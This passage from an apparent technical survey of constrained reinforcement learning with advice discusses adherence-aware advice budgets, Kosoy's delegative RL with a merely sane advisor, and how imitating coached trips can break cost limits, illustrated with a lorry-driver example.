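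Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, reverse the roles, so that a machine advises a person. The person follows each piece of advice only with some probability, called the adherence level. At each step the machine can either recommend an action or say nothing and leave the person to act as usual. The person might ask for at most D messages per episode, which gives the CMDP

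maximise J(π) subject to E[number of messages] ≤ D

Alternatively, each message could incur a penalty β, the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. Suppose a message would raise the expected score at three moments in a game, by 5, 3 and 1 points, and that these gains don't affect one another. With D = 1, the machine should send a message only at the first moment, and any penalty between 3 and 5 leads to the same behaviour. With D = 1.5, it should always send one at the first moment and half the time at the second, for a gain of 6.5. The matching penalty is 3, which makes sending a message and staying silent equally good at the second moment, just as the two roads were equally good for the lorry driver at λ = 6.

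A penalty for giving advice is still useful for finding the moments when advice matters. Chen and colleagues prove that if the machine speaks under a penalty of β, its advice, followed by the best advice from then on, is worth at least β more than staying silent for the rest of the episode. They tested this on a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. At a penalty of 0.3, the machine gave the star-chaser almost no advice in the first part of the map, which had many stars and hardly any walls. It gave the wall-avoider little advice in the second part, which was almost all walls.

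Chen and colleagues' learning algorithm explores once and can then plan for any limit. After training with D = 1, it also produced near-optimal advice for limits from 2 to 5, whereas a standard CMDP algorithm did well only at the limit it had trained for. The same approach could, in principle, ration a human coach's attention during training. But the effect of a message would be harder to estimate, because a coached agent changes as it learns, while Chen and colleagues assume that the policy of the person receiving advice stays fixed.

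### Delegating to an advisor

Advice improves the outcome in these budget problems. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) uses advice to avoid irreversible mistakes. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates the choice to an advisor and watches what the advisor does.

Kosoy measures value as a discounted average, so it always lies between 0 and 1. A catastrophic action lowers this average by an amount that does not shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. Driving the lorry into a river is catastrophic because it ends all future income, while wasting a day is not, because one day matters less and less as the future gets longer. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if

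- the advisor never takes a catastrophic action;
- in every state, the advisor has a probability above ε of taking some action that is close to optimal.

The advisor can therefore be quite bad at the task. For example, a driver who never goes near the river but takes a good route only one day in twenty satisfies both conditions with ε just under 0.05.

The agent starts with a list of possible environments, each with a description of how the advisor would behave there. It picks one of these possibilities at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and plans as if it were true. Broadly, the agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every possibility the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor and uses the advisor's choice to narrow the list.

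For a finite list, Kosoy proves that the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most of order (1 − γ)^¼. The loss therefore approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead, but making the planning horizon 16 times longer only halves the bound. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, so the agent relies on the advisor mainly at the beginning.

No agent could achieve this without prior knowledge or help. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which describes an earlier version of the method, points out that the same action may be a trap in one environment and necessary in another, and that the agent cannot tell the two environments apart beforehand. In that version, only the advisor knew the reward, and it had to be much closer to rational. The paper's theorem also allows a penalty for each delegation, which plays the same role as Chen and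 colleagues' penalty for each message.

The agent learns from the advisor's behaviour which actions the advisor would never take, and avoids them. The second condition ensures that a nearly optimal action remains available, but the first is more demanding. Kosoy calls the requirements unrealistic for humans because they assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, and notes that this makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes.

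The theorem covers irreversible mistakes. Kosoy assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start, which only excludes states the agent could never get to. The agent doesn't need to be able to return to a state after leaving it. One reader objected that this assumption seems to limit the theorem to ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to any state.

However, the guarantee has no separate cost or limit. One complaint from the village doesn't reduce the driver's future income, so it isn't a catastrophe in Kosoy's sense, and the agent could learn to take the fast road every day.

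### The combined problem

Limits and advice can be part of the same model. The following version is assembled from the definitions of the CMDP and the CAMDP and is not taken from a published paper. It keeps the tasks and coaching functions of the CAMDP and adds a cost g with two limits:

maximise J(π) over advice-free policies π(a|s,τ), subject to

- J_g(π) ≤ d for the final policy;
- J_g(qₖ) ≤ d_train for every policy qₖ that acts during coaching.

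The first limit changes which final policy is best, as in any CMDP. The second does not change the best final policy but restricts how the agent may search for it. The designer can set d_train as high as they like for training in a simulator, but may need to set it lower than d for training on a real road, because a learning agent is less predictable. A designer could add a third limit on the expected number of pieces of advice, like Chen and colleagues' D.

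SAILR addresses a closely related problem. It controls risk both during and after training, and its final policy acts without help. But its backup policy only rescues the agent, whereas a coach could also show the agent where the reward is.

Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose the village is empty on 40% of days, and a lorry passing through on those days brings no complaint. A coach who knows which days these are recommends the fast road on exactly those days, so the coached trips have a cost of 0. A driver who copies these trips without knowing when the village is empty takes the fast road on a random 40% of days, and on 60% of those days somebody is there to complain. The cost is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which would break a limit of 0.1 that the coached trips met.

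Advice can't enforce the training limit by itself either. Until grounding is complete, saying "stop" won't protect the agent from a cliff, so a shield would have to cover that phase unless it takes place in a simulator. Even after grounding, the agent may misread advice in an unfamiliar task.

J_g(π) also averages over tasks. If the driver has four equally common routes and causes one complaint per trip on one route and none on the others, the average cost is 0.25. People who live along that route would have good reason to want a separate limit for each task.

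### How imitation can break the limit

In the original two-road example, every fast trip brings a complaint. If a coach in a hurry sends the driver along the fast road on 40% of trips, then after advice distillation the advice-free policy takes the fast road equally often.

| Policy | Share on the fast road | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible policy | 25% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
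| Imitator of the coached trips | 40% | 6.4 | 0.40 |

The imitator's cost is 60% over the limit of 0.25. The CAMDP's objective contains only the return, so it ranks the imitator above the best feasible policy. The cloning objective doesn't penalize the excess cost either, and more coaching of the same kind would make the driver more likely to settle on 40%.

One remedy is to put the limit into the cloning objective. If p is the share of trips on the fast road, the driver would maximise

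0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p) − λp

The best p is 0.4 without the penalty and exactly 0.25 with λ = 0.8. Here a fixed penalty makes the 25% policy the only optimal one, which was impossible when the driver maximised reward minus a penalty. The logarithms are concave, so the objective has a single peak instead of a tie between the two roads. The designer would still have to find the right λ, for instance by primal-dual learning.

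This fixes the cost but doesn't make the policy optimal in general. If a cautious coach had used the fast road on only 10% of trips, the imitator would do the same and earn 4.6, although the limit allows 5.5. To close that gap, the agent has to learn from reward as well as imitation, as in SAGE.

Another remedy is to put a shield on the coached trips, so that no more than 25% of them are fast. The imitator then learns the 25% policy if the program records the road the driver actually took. If it instead records the road the driver proposed before the shield intervened, the imitator learns 40% again, and the excess fast trips appear once the shield is removed.

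Whichever remedy the designer uses, they have to measure the cost on the advice-free policy, since imitation errors can take it into situations that no coached trip covered. This is easy for the driver. In 100 unaided trips, the imitator would cause about 40 complaints, compared with about 25 for a policy at the limit, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the test would also expose the village to the disturbance behind those 40 complaints. A shield that blocks the fast road would let the tester count how often the driver proposes it without sending any lorries down it. In a longer task this count is less reliable, because each blocked action changes the situations the agent meets next.
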